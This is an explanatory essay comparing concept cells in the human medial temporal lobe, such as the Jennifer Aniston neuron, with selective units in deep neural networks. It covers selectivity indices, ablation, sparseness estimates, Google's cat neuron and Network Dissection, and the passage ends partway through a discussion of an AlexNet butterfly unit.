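# Learning by Forgetting and the Jennifer Aniston Neuron in Deep Neural Networks

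## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, reported a cell in the hippocampus of an epilepsy patient that fired in response to seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else among the 87 pictures they showed. "Jennifer Aniston neuron" has since become the common name for a brain cell that seems to represent one person or thing.

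Deep neural networks, the programs that recognise images and generate text, also consist of many small elements that respond more strongly to some inputs than to others. Do any of these elements respond to only one concept, and does the network's performance depend on them? These questions need different experiments, because a network could still recognise cats well without an element that responds only to cats.

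### Layers, units and activations

A deep neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. The first layer takes in the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and each later layer takes in the output of the layer before it. Layers consist of what much of the literature calls neurons; here they are called units to distinguish them from brain cells. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that input, which is roughly analogous to a brain cell's firing rate.

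Training sets the network's weights. An image classifier trains on pictures that are each labelled with one class, such as "cat" or "truck". The training procedure compares the network's answer with the label, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training accuracy is the share of these pictures that the network labels correctly after training. Test accuracy is the share it labels correctly among pictures not used in training. Training accuracy can be much higher than test accuracy, because a large network can memorise its training pictures one by one. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, deliberately produced such networks by shuffling the labels at random. Their networks still reached a training accuracy of nearly 100 per cent, although random labels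 contain no pattern that applies to new pictures.

The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, and the network's answer is the class whose unit is most active. The task requires each output unit to respond to one class, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020) left these units out of their analysis in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. The units of interest are in the layers between input and output, where the task doesn't specify what each unit should respond to.

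Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes one activation at each position. The resulting grid of activations, called a feature map, shows where the pattern the filter responds to occurs. Because all positions in a map share the same weights, Morcos and colleagues count the whole map as one unit, and most later papers do the same.

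A language model takes in text and predicts the next word or fragment of a word. Each unit produces a separate activation at every position in the text, and there need not be any classes. A unit might respond to a person's name, a grammatical feature, or the sentiment of a product review.

### Grandmother cells and distributed representations

Neuroscientists had argued about cells of the Aniston kind for decades before anyone recorded one, mostly under the name "grandmother cell". Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, defines it as a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex and meaningful thing, such as the sight of one's grandmother. Jerome Lettvin coined the term around 1969 in a tall tale for his students at MIT. (Gross also gives the date as 1967, but the tale borrows its patient from Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*, a novel of 1969.)

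In the tale, a neurosurgeon from the Urals locates some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether she appears upside down, in a photograph or in caricature. He treats the mother-obsessed Portnoy by destroying every one of them. Portnoy wakes up and remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursday nights, but he cannot say who cooked them. He still understands what a mother is but no longer remembers his own. The surgeon then turns to the cells that respond to grandmothers.

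Even if the story is a joke, the surgeon does what researchers now do with artificial networks. He records which cells respond to mothers, then removes them to see what is lost. Neither Lettvin nor Gross requires that only one cell stand for a grandmother, and Gross points out that a person with many such cells could lose one or two and still recognise her.

Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed the same thing in 1967, under the name "gnostic" neurons. Konorski started from the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly specific patterns. He reasoned that if this progression continued, the highest stage should contain cells for faces, hands and places. Because some patients could no longer recognise faces after damage to one part of the brain, he also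 concluded that cells for the same category lie together. Gross and his colleagues later found cells in monkeys that respond to faces and hands. But even the most selective face cells usually fire, more weakly, to a variety of individual faces, so Gross doubts that they meet the strict definition.

The rival idea is a distributed representation. In Gross's illustration, one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair and a third to several different old women, and only the pattern across all of them identifies a particular grandmother. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the standard definitions for artificial networks. A local representation uses one unit for each entity, while a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities.

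A network that gives each of ten classes its own unit needs ten units. If it instead represents each class by a pattern across several on-off units, four are enough, because they have sixteen possible patterns. The patterns can be chosen so that each unit is on for exactly five classes. Someone who inspected one of these units alone might find it on for cats, trucks, frogs and two other classes, and would probably call it meaningless.

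Besides this economy, Hinton and colleagues point to generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, changing the connections to store this fact also alters the effects of the gorilla pattern, and the network becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too. With one unit per animal, new connections on the chimpanzee unit leave the gorilla unit unchanged, so the designer has to add another mechanism for generalising. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a recent version of the same objection to grandmother cells. However, when facts are unrelated, overlap causes storing one to interfere with another. Local representations are also much easier for a person to read, which is much of their appeal to anyone who wants to know how a network works.

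A network could also fall between these extremes and use a few units for each concept, much as Horace Barlow suggested in 1972 that the brain uses a small number of cells for each percept. The debate continues, and Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, still describe the match between single neurons and single concepts as a fundamental question for neuroscience and AI. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) examines this question in several families of language models. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, find it surprising that readable single units exist at all, since researchers generally assume that a dedicated unit for each concept is inefficient and fragile.

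### Measuring selectivity

Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class or concept than to the others. Morcos and colleagues adapted a measure from neuroscience that many later experiments reuse. They show the network the test pictures and compute the unit's mean activation for each class (for a feature map, they first average over all positions in the map). Then they take the highest of these class means, μ_max, and the mean over all the other classes, μ_rest, and compute

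selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

For units whose activations cannot be negative, the index runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the unit's mean activation is the same for every class, and 1 if the unit is active for one class only.

If a unit averages 2.0 on cats and 0.5 across the other classes, its index is (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.6, and most people would call it a cat unit. But the 0.5 is an average, so it can include a strong response to another class. With ten classes, a unit that averages 2.0 on cats, 1.9 on dogs and about 0.3 on each of the remaining eight also scores 0.6, and "cat unit" would be a poor name for it.

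Suppose one of the four on-off units from the example above has an activation of 1.0 on five of the ten classes and 0 on the rest. The highest class mean is 1.0. Of the nine other classes, four have a mean of 1.0 and five a mean of 0, so μ_rest is 4/9, or about 0.44. The index is (1 − 0.44) / (1 + 0.44), or about 0.38, which is low for a unit that splits the classes perfectly into two groups. This unit even provides more information about a picture's class than a perfect cat unit, which is on for cats and off for everything else and has an index of 1. If the ten classes are equally common, the splitting unit's state gives one bit of information about the class. The cat unit's state gives about 0.47 bits, because it is off nine times out of ten, and being off only rules out cats.

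Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index has a weakness, since it is low for a unit with a little information about every class. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures in bits how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, and got similar results. I still take a low index only as evidence that a unit doesn't respond much more strongly to one class than to the others.

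Selectivity has other definitions, and values from one can't be converted into values from another. Knauer and Rodner rank all units by how much information each carries about a concept, and give a unit a higher score when fewer other units match it. They define the unit's selectivity for that concept as this score divided by the sum of its scores for all the concepts tested, so testing fewer concepts tends to give higher values. They applied this measure to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using medical diagnosis codes as the concepts. Most units were not selective for any code, and the highest value was 0.73, which they considered too low for a grandmother cell.

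All these measures apply to one unit at a time. A concept can also correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. A network can therefore encode "cat" cleanly along a direction even if no single unit has a high index for cats.

### Ablation and importance

Ablation, also called deletion, removes a unit's influence by fixing its activation at a constant value, usually zero, for every input. The weights don't change, so the experimenter can restore the unit and try the next one. Morcos and Barrett (2018) remark in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that neuroscientists routinely do similar experiments but cannot do them as precisely.

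The choice of constant matters somewhat. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing each unit at its own average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero, and they used zero from then on.

A unit's importance is the amount by which performance falls when the experimenter ablates it. This amount depends on which performance is measured. Suppose a network has ten equally common classes, and ablating one unit cuts accuracy on cats from 90 to 40 per cent but changes nothing else. Overall accuracy then falls by only five points, so the unit is vital for cats but of modest importance overall.

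Selectivity is measured by recording a unit's activity and importance by intervening on the unit, and neither measurement can replace the other. A network might have two identical cat units, each with a selectivity index of 1 and each enough for the later layers to recognise a cat. Deleting one would then have no effect, but deleting both would stop the network from recognising cats. In the four-unit code, every unit has an index of only 0.38, yet deleting any one leaves only eight patterns for ten classes, so the network has to confuse some of them. In real image classifiers, Morcos and Barrett found little relationship between selectivity and importance.

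The two cat units are an example of redundancy, where several units carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos warn that redundancy can mislead anyone who deletes units one at a time, because a property the network depends on will look dispensable if other units share it. They add that ablation tests a network that was trained with the deleted unit in place, so it cannot show whether a network could have learned the task without ever having such a unit.

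Neuroscience has a similar dispute. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) argues that grandmother cells lack causal efficacy, partly because its authors found no report of a patient who had lost only the ability to recognise one highly familiar object. Redundancy weakens that argument. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon had to pick out 18,000 cells by hand. If thousands of cells respond to the same grandmother and are scattered among cells for other things, no ordinary injury would remove all of them and spare the rest.

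### "Learning by forgetting"

The phrase "learning by forgetting" comes from the title of a popular KDnuggets article of June 2020 that retold DeepMind's deletion experiments for data scientists. The body of the article doesn't use the phrase, but describes the method as a way to learn about particular neurons in a network by damaging the network. The researcher is therefore the one who learns, and "forgetting" is a loose word for ablation. The word may have come from Quian Quiroga's book *The Forgetting Machine*, which the article praises.

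Machine learning researchers also use the word "forgetting" in two other senses. In *Learning by Active Forgetting for Neural Networks*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2021) treat forgetting as a training aid. They add a layer that suppresses less useful units while the network trains, and they report that this improves accuracy on new data. The other sense is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when someone retrains a network on new material. *Theory of Intelligence with Forgetting* mentions it as a possible exception to the rule that deep networks do not forget.

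## Recordings from single cells in the human brain

The recordings that revealed the Aniston cell were possible only because the patients already needed electrodes in their brains. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) explain in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* that drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. A surgeon can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures start, but first has to find it. If scans and scalp electrodes don't locate it, the surgeon implants thin probes in several suspect areas, and the patient stays in hospital for a few days to a couple of weeks while doctors wait for seizures.

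The doctors choose the sites for medical reasons alone. One common site is the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in each side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. It is critical for forming new memories, and almost everything known about concept cells comes from recordings made there.

### How the recordings are made

Each probe contains a bundle of fine wires that stick out a few millimetres beyond its tip. A wire picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of several nearby cells at once. Software sorts the spikes by shape, because spikes from the same cell look alike. In one 16-minute recording, Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes on a single wire. Only about 1 per cent came from a cell that fired in response to a picture of the Taj Mahal and was nearly silent otherwise. Before sorting, the other cells' spikes hid this response.

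Sometimes the software can't separate the activity of neighbouring cells. Neuroscientists call each sorted signal a "single unit" if it comes from one cell and a "multi-unit" if it mixes several. This report calls both "signals" to avoid confusion with the units of artificial networks.

To find which pictures a cell responds to, researchers start with a screening session. The patient views about a hundred pictures on a laptop in random order, each shown six times for one second, and presses a key to indicate whether the picture contains a person. This task is only meant to hold the patient's attention. The pictures show celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen to suit the patient's interests. A few hours later, the researchers show several different views of whatever the cell responded to. They can't wait much longer because recording conditions sometimes change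 within hours, and they may no longer be able to record from the same cell.

### What the 2005 study found

Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 signals in 21 sessions with eight patients. They counted a response only if the median number of spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and more than five standard deviations above the signal's usual level. By this standard, 132 signals, about 13 per cent, responded to at least one picture. On average, each of these responded to 2.8 per cent of the pictures in its session.

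A cell that responds to one photograph of Aniston might be responding to her hair or to the lighting, so the researchers tested whether each responsive signal responded similarly to different pictures of the same person. They scored each signal using the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of how well a quantity separates two groups. The score is 1 if every picture of the person produced more spikes than every other picture in the session. It is about 0.5 if the person's pictures are scattered at random among the others when all are ranked by spike count. The researchers computed the same score for 99 random sets of pictures and called a signal invariant if the real set scored higher than all of them.

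Of the 132 responsive signals, 51 passed this test, with a median score of 0.94. Most of them responded most strongly to a particular person, and the rest to a landmark, a kind of animal or a food. These 51 are 39 per cent of the responsive signals but only 5 per cent of all those recorded. Neither figure gives the true share of such cells in the brain, since a cell that didn't respond might have fired for something that wasn't pictured.

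The Aniston cell scored 1. It produced almost five spikes on average between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds after one of her seven pictures appeared, compared with 0.02 spikes in the 0.7 seconds before a picture.

The researchers also showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions. Eight of the 132 responsive signals responded to a person or object and to the matching name but to no other name. The best known came from a cell in another patient's hippocampus, which fired in response to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, although these have no visual feature in common. It also fired in response to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not to pictures of Catwoman without her.

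Later experiments also used spoken names. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes a 2009 report of a hippocampal cell that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her name, whether written on a screen or spoken by a computer. The cell fired more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another cell, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else in the session.

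A signal in one patient's hippocampus responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple in India. The patient believed that all the pictures showed the Sydney Opera House, and the signal also responded to the words "Sydney Opera". The responses therefore followed what the patient took the building to be, which is consistent with the rule of one landmark per cell.

*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) describes a similar effect in an experiment that blended two familiar faces, such as Whoopi Goldberg's and Bob Marley's, into an ambiguous one. A cell that responded more to Goldberg than to Marley fired strongly when the patient recognised the blend as Goldberg, but not when the patient recognised it as Marley.

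### Brad Pitt, Lisa Kudrow and learned associations

In the main experiment, the Aniston cell didn't respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, then her husband, though the paper qualifies this by referring to its supplementary figures. A cell that simply detected Aniston, as the nickname suggests, should have responded to those pictures too.

The following day the researchers repeated the experiment with many more pictures related to Aniston. The discoverers report in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* that the cell now also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Kubska and Kamiński infer that the cell probably responded to the series. That would explain the response to both actresses, and pictures of the other four leading actors could be used to test it. In any case, the name "Jennifer Aniston neuron" partly reflects which pictures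 were on the laptop on the first day.

Other cells have also responded to two things, often ones that are closely associated. One cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, characters from *Star Wars*. Four weeks before the British royal wedding of 2011, Rey and colleagues recorded a cell that responded to Prince William, to Kate Middleton and to the two of them together.

Patients can learn such pairings within a session. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment by Ison and colleagues, who first found the person a cell responded to most and a place to which it did not respond. They then showed the patient composite pictures of the person at the place, such as Aniston near the Eiffel Tower. After several viewings, the cell responded to the place as well. A cell can therefore come to respond to more things over time, and an experimenter who records from it early may find only one of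 them.

### Why one responsive cell implies many

Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried stated their conclusion in the title of a 2008 article, *Sparse but not "Grandmother-cell" coding in the medial temporal lobe*. "Sparse" means that only a small share of cells respond to any one thing. Their original paper had already given three reasons for not calling these cells grandmother cells. Some signals responded to more than one person or object. A half-hour session covers only a tiny part of what a patient knows, so a cell that fires only to Aniston might also fire to something the researchers didn't show. They also found pictures that made cells fire in so little time, which suggests that each cell responds to more than one person or object.

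The third reason is the strongest because it uses the ease of the discovery as evidence. Suppose researchers record 40 cells, show pictures of 100 different things, and find that one cell responds to one picture. That is one response in 40 × 100 = 4,000 pairings of a cell with a thing, so the simplest estimate is that any given cell has a 1 in 4,000 chance of responding to any given thing.

The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons. At a rate of 1 in 4,000, about 250,000 of them respond to each object. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each neuron responds to between 2.5 and 7.5 of them. If only one neuron in the billion responded to Aniston, the chance of finding it among the 40 would be 1 in 25 million.

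Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, made this calculation with real data from 1,425 signals recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. They define sparseness, a, as the fraction of all stored things to which a cell responds. If a brain stores U things, a strict grandmother cell has a = 1/U. In a fully distributed code, each cell responds to half of the stored things, so a = 1/2.

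Before looking at the data, they treat every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a cell then responds to r of S pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density of a:

f(a | r) = (S + 1) · C(S, r) · a^r · (1 − a)^(S − r),

where C(S, r) is the number of ways to choose r pictures out of S. For one response to 100 pictures, this curve peaks at 1 per cent. For no responses it peaks at zero but leaves room for small positive values, because the cell's preferred thing might not have been among the pictures. Waydo and colleagues extended the formula to whole sessions, so that the many cells that never responded also pull the estimate down.

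With the same strict threshold for a response as in 2005, the average curve had a mean of 0.54 per cent and a peak at 0.23 per cent. A looser threshold gave a mean of 1.2 per cent and a peak at 0.70 per cent. The paper concludes that *a* most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent. At 0.54 per cent, about five million cells respond to a typical picture, and each cell responds to about 50 to 150 different things.

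They regard these numbers as upper bounds. Electrodes miss most nearby cells because those cells stay silent for the whole session, and the silent cells may be the most selective. The pictures also favour people and places that the patient knows well, and more cells probably respond to these than to unfamiliar ones. If some of the recorded cells don't represent objects at all, that would bias the numbers downwards, but leaving out half of the unresponsive signals raised the mean only from 0.54 to 0.9 per cent.

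A single value of a for all cells does not fit the data perfectly. With a sparseness of 0.54 per cent, about 16 signals should respond to at least one picture in an average session with 42 signals and 88 pictures. Only about eight did, and together they responded to about 16 pictures. Responses were concentrated in fewer cells than the model predicts, which suggests that some cells respond to many more things than others. The range of 50 to 150 is an average, so a minority of cells could still respond to only a few things.

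This rules out the version of the grandmother cell idea with one cell per person, but Lettvin's story never required that. In the version worth testing, many cells can represent the same person, but each cell represents only one. If eight of 42 signals respond during a session, this version implies that nearly a fifth of the recorded cells represent the few dozen people and things on the screen. That would leave too few cells for the thousands of others that the patient knows.

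Waydo and colleagues mention that the cells might keep track of what is recent or familiar. Such a memory might hold only a few hundred things at a time, so each cell could respond to just one or a few of them. Millions of cells would still respond to each picture, so the estimate of cells per concept is more secure than the estimate of concepts per cell.

### The case for localist coding

Some researchers think the discoverers gave up the idea of grandmother cells too quickly. They defend localist coding, another name for local representation. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that the single-cell studies don't support distributed representations. By his definition, which Roy quotes, a localist cell codes for one familiar thing, does not directly contribute to representing anything else, and has an output that an observer can interpret without looking at other cells. In *Measuring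 sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) praised Bowers for bringing psychological models and recordings together, but still rejected grandmother cells.

Bowers's definition distinguishes what a cell responds to from what it represents. A cell that fires strongly to Winfrey and weakly to Goldberg could still be a Winfrey cell, as long as the rest of the brain doesn't use the weak firing to identify Goldberg. This distinction is reasonable, but recordings alone can't show whether it applies, because they measure when a cell fires, not what other cells do with its output.

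Asim Roy, who works on information systems, uses a weaker definition. In *A theory of the brain* (2012), he argues that a localist cell only needs a meaning of its own, which an observer can read without knowing what other cells are doing. A cell can still be localist if it has duplicates or responds to several things. His example is a well-known computer simulation of reading in which some units stand for letters and others for words. The unit for the letter T is active during many different words, but it always stands for T. On this view, a cell that fired to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, but not to other landmarks, might also have one meaning.

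Roy's main experimental evidence is a study by Cerf and colleagues in which patients controlled a picture by thought. The researchers had found four cells in each patient that each responded most strongly to a different image. They superimposed two of these images, for example Aniston and the actor James Brolin, and asked the patient to concentrate on one. A computer compared the firing of the cells every tenth of a second and made the matching image more visible. The patients made the right image fully visible in 596 of 864 trials, or 69 per cent. According to Roy, the computer read the thought "Aniston" from the Aniston cell alone.

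I don't think the experiment shows that much. The computer had to choose between two images the researchers had picked in advance, and it did so by comparing cells. If the Aniston cell also fires to Kudrow and dozens of other things, its firing can distinguish Aniston from Brolin, but an observer with no list of candidates couldn't infer from it that the patient was thinking of Aniston. Both sides would expect the computer to succeed under these conditions.

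In a later article, Roy widens the claim further by counting cells for whole categories, such as animals or houses, as grandmother cells, reasoning that a category is also an abstract concept. Roy also states that 40 per cent of medial temporal lobe cells have this explicit tuning, citing the discoverers' 2008 article. The matching figure in the 2005 paper is the 39 per cent above, which is a share of only the signals that responded to something.

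Researchers still disagree about whether the things one cell responds to have anything in common. If they do, as with the two *Friends* actresses, a localist can say that the cell stands for a broader concept, and the disagreement is largely about what to call it. If a cell responds to a hundred unrelated things, no single label describes them all, and other cells are needed to tell which one is present. The known pairs favour the first possibility, but experimenters find related pairs more easily because, after finding an Aniston cell, they show more pictures related to her.

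### Context, memory and sleep

Writers often describe concept cells as independent of context. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) uses the term because the cells that fired to Winfrey's picture also fired to her written name. Here "context" means the form in which a person appears, and the evidence for this kind of independence is good. The word can also mean who or what appears with the person, or the story the person is part of. The Pitt pictures and the composites with the Eiffel Tower suggest that this second kind of context can matter.

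The most detailed recent recordings come from *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026), which followed 1,415 signals in 17 patients from an evening experiment through the night to the next morning. Of these signals, 339 responded to at least one picture. The researchers excluded 25 that responded to more than one, leaving 314 selective signals. Of those, 86 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed, and only these counted as concept cells.

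That is 27 per cent, compared with eight of 132 responsive signals in 2005, but the two shares are not comparable because the 2005 study tested whether a signal responded alike to several pictures of the same person, while Niediek and colleagues required a response to one picture and its name. They also removed the 25 signals with two or more preferred pictures, so the 314 aren't evidence that cells usually have only one. The removed signals may also have included the cells with learned associations.

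Concept cells were more common in the amygdala and hippocampus than in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring region that provides input to the hippocampus. In the amygdala, 40 of 93 selective signals also responded to the name, compared with 31 of 98 in the hippocampus and 15 of 123 in the parahippocampal cortex. Responses to names thus seem to become more common further along the path from the eyes to memory.

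For each patient, the researchers turned six to twelve of the effective pictures into a short illustrated story. The patient learned the story and then recalled its items in order. The cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture reappeared than when the patient was recalling other items. No picture of the item was visible then, so the cells were responding to a memory. The cells already had these preferences before the patients first saw the story, and many of the preferences lasted at least 24 hours. For these reasons Niediek and colleagues also call the cells context-independent, although they did not compare responses to the same person in different stories.

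The story may have affected which cells fired together. During slow-wave sleep, the deep stage that many theories link to memory storage, pairs of hippocampal concept cells whose concepts appeared in the same story fired together more than pairs of unresponsive cells with similar firing rates. The difference was largest during ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus, when the average correlation was 0.18 for concept cells and 0.04 for the others. But this comparison included only 13 pairs of concept cells, and cells for related things might fire together without any story.

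To test for an effect of learning, the researchers turned to the larger group of selective cells. Pairs that fired together most during recall also did so during sleep, but did not differ significantly from the other pairs before the experiment. A second analysis weakens this evidence. Joint firing during recall correlated about equally with joint firing before the experiment (0.22) and during slow-wave sleep (0.20). Only the sleep correlation was significant, and it was based on about twice as many pairs. The correlation with the learning phase, 0.46, is more convincing. During sleep, the cells did not fire in the order of the story. In the hippocampus, 11 of 28 pairs with a clear order followed the story's sequence, which is no better than chance.

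A second set of recordings from 2026, reported in *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, covers 1,770 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of 15 patients. In the main single-cell task, the patients saw 500 pictures from 50 object categories instead of pictures chosen for each patient. Some cells responded to particular categories, and the responses of others varied with how memorable a picture was. Such cells would count as grandmother cells under Roy's wide definition but not under the strict one.

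### What happens without these cells

The nearest evidence on whether a person needs these cells to recognise Aniston comes from patients who lost much more tissue. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* (Navajas, Rey and Quian Quiroga, 2014) discusses patients with damage to both medial temporal lobes, including H.M., whose surgeon had removed parts of these lobes to treat his epilepsy. These patients had great difficulty forming and retrieving memories of events, but they could still recognise faces they had learned before the damage.

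Timing suggests the same thing. Concept cells start firing about 0.3 seconds after a picture appears. Brain activity that predicts whether someone consciously sees a face peaks earlier, at about 0.17 seconds, and over a different part of the brain. Navajas and colleagues conclude that recognition happens elsewhere and that concept cells then connect the recognised person with memories and associations. The Aniston cell may therefore not be needed to recognise Aniston, even if it responds to her almost perfectly.

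The damage in these patients destroyed far more than concept cells, so it can't show what the concept cells contributed to the lost memories. None of the studies described here removed a single concept cell from a person and tested what the person lost. A useful test would have to silence most of the cells that respond to one familiar person, which Waydo and colleagues estimate to number in the millions, and many of those cells would also respond to other things.

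## Recordings from units in artificial networks

A neuroscientist recording from the hippocampus has about half an hour to show a hundred pictures, and can record only the few dozen cells that happen to lie near the wires. In an artificial network, a researcher can record the activation of every unit for each of a million pictures, and can repeat the experiment later on exactly the same units. The difficulty is deciding what the activations mean. Researchers have counted either no highly selective units in a single layer or more than a thousand, depending on how they measured selectivity.

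### Finding what excites a unit

The simplest method resembles the screening session in the hospital. The researcher shows the network many pictures, ranks them by the unit's activation and inspects the top ones. If they all contain lamps, the researcher calls the unit a lamp unit.

Another method creates a new picture. It starts from an arbitrary pattern, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. If f(x) is the unit's activation for picture x, the aim is to find

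x* = argmax f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = 1.

The condition fixes the overall size of the pixel values, so the procedure can't raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. The result is often a noisy pattern that nobody can interpret, so later versions search only among realistic pictures that a second network produces.

The top pictures are limited to what the collection contains, and the search can get stuck on a picture that no small change improves, even when a very different picture would excite the unit more.

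### The cat neuron

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues used both methods on the unit that became known as Google's "cat neuron". They cited the 2005 brain recordings as part of their inspiration and asked whether a network could develop such a unit without labels.

In "Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" (2012), Le and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct the frames from its own activations. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. They then showed the network 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. For each unit, they tried 20 activation thresholds, counted every picture that activated the unit above the threshold as a cat, and kept the best accuracy. The best unit classified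 74.8 per cent of the pictures correctly. In similar tests, the best unit for human faces reached 81.7 per cent and the best for human bodies 76.7 per cent.

Always answering "not a cat" would be correct 64.8 per cent of the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Picking the best of many units also favours one that scored well by chance. The researchers checked for this by running the same test on the untrained network, whose weights were random. Its best unit reached 66.0 per cent, so training did make a difference. Even so, the cat neuron misclassified about one picture in four, whereas the Aniston cell's firing separated her pictures from the others without error.

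Another control showed that the training pictures mattered. When Le and colleagues removed every frame in which a face detector found a face and retrained the network, the accuracy of the best face unit fell from 81.7 to 72.5 per cent. That is slightly worse than the 74 per cent they got by comparing each test picture with the best of 100,000 patches cut from the training frames.

### Object detectors in scene classifiers

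Later researchers studied networks trained with labels and looked for units that were selective for concepts the labels didn't name. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network trained on 2.4 million pictures of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they took the 60 pictures that activated it most. To find which part of each picture was responsible, they covered one small patch at a time, at about 5,000 positions, and measured how much the activation changed.

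Paid online workers looked at the 60 regions, named what they had in common and marked the ones that didn't fit. The unit's precision is the share that fitted. Zhou and colleagues accepted the workers' label if precision was above 75 per cent. By their count, 141 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer detected objects. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each lamp unit favoured a different type of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated more closely with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54).

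Asking people to label every unit is slow. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a collection of pictures in which people had already marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the collection. The positions above the threshold are the unit's active region. They then compared this region with the region labelled as a given concept, using the intersection over union:

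IoU = (positions both active and labelled) / (positions active, labelled or both).

The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose the collection has 10,000 positions. The unit is active at 50 of them, and people have labelled 100 as "lamp". If 30 of the active positions are on lamps, the union is 50 + 100 − 30 = 120 positions and the score is 30/120, or 0.25. If only six are on lamps, the score is 6/144, or about 0.042, and the unit still passes as a lamp detector, although 44 of its 50 active positions are on something else. An average of only 0.5 active positions would fall on lamps by chance, so the label does carry information. It means that the unit is disproportionately active on lamps, but the unit may also respond to many other things.

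Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked. Their method is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to counting the detectors in one. It also can't identify a unit whose concept nobody has labelled.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Earlier work had found no difference, which would suggest that people can find a meaning in almost any combination. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene network and applied a random rotation, which replaces the units with 256 weighted combinations that together carry the same information. The combinations matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

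Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to a larger scene network and found that the 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object. One unit matched airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09, although the training labels included only related scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". They tested this unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 classes, two of which are kinds of airplane. A threshold on the unit's activation separated airplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, which is the average of the share of airplanes accepted and the share of other pictures rejected.

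### A butterfly unit under several measures

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units and got very different results. They recorded the activations of units in AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, for the 721,536 pictures it classified correctly.

One unit looked like an almost perfect detector of Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were Monarchs, so someone who looked only at the top nine would see at least eight Monarchs and probably nine. Its selectivity index was also high, at 0.92.

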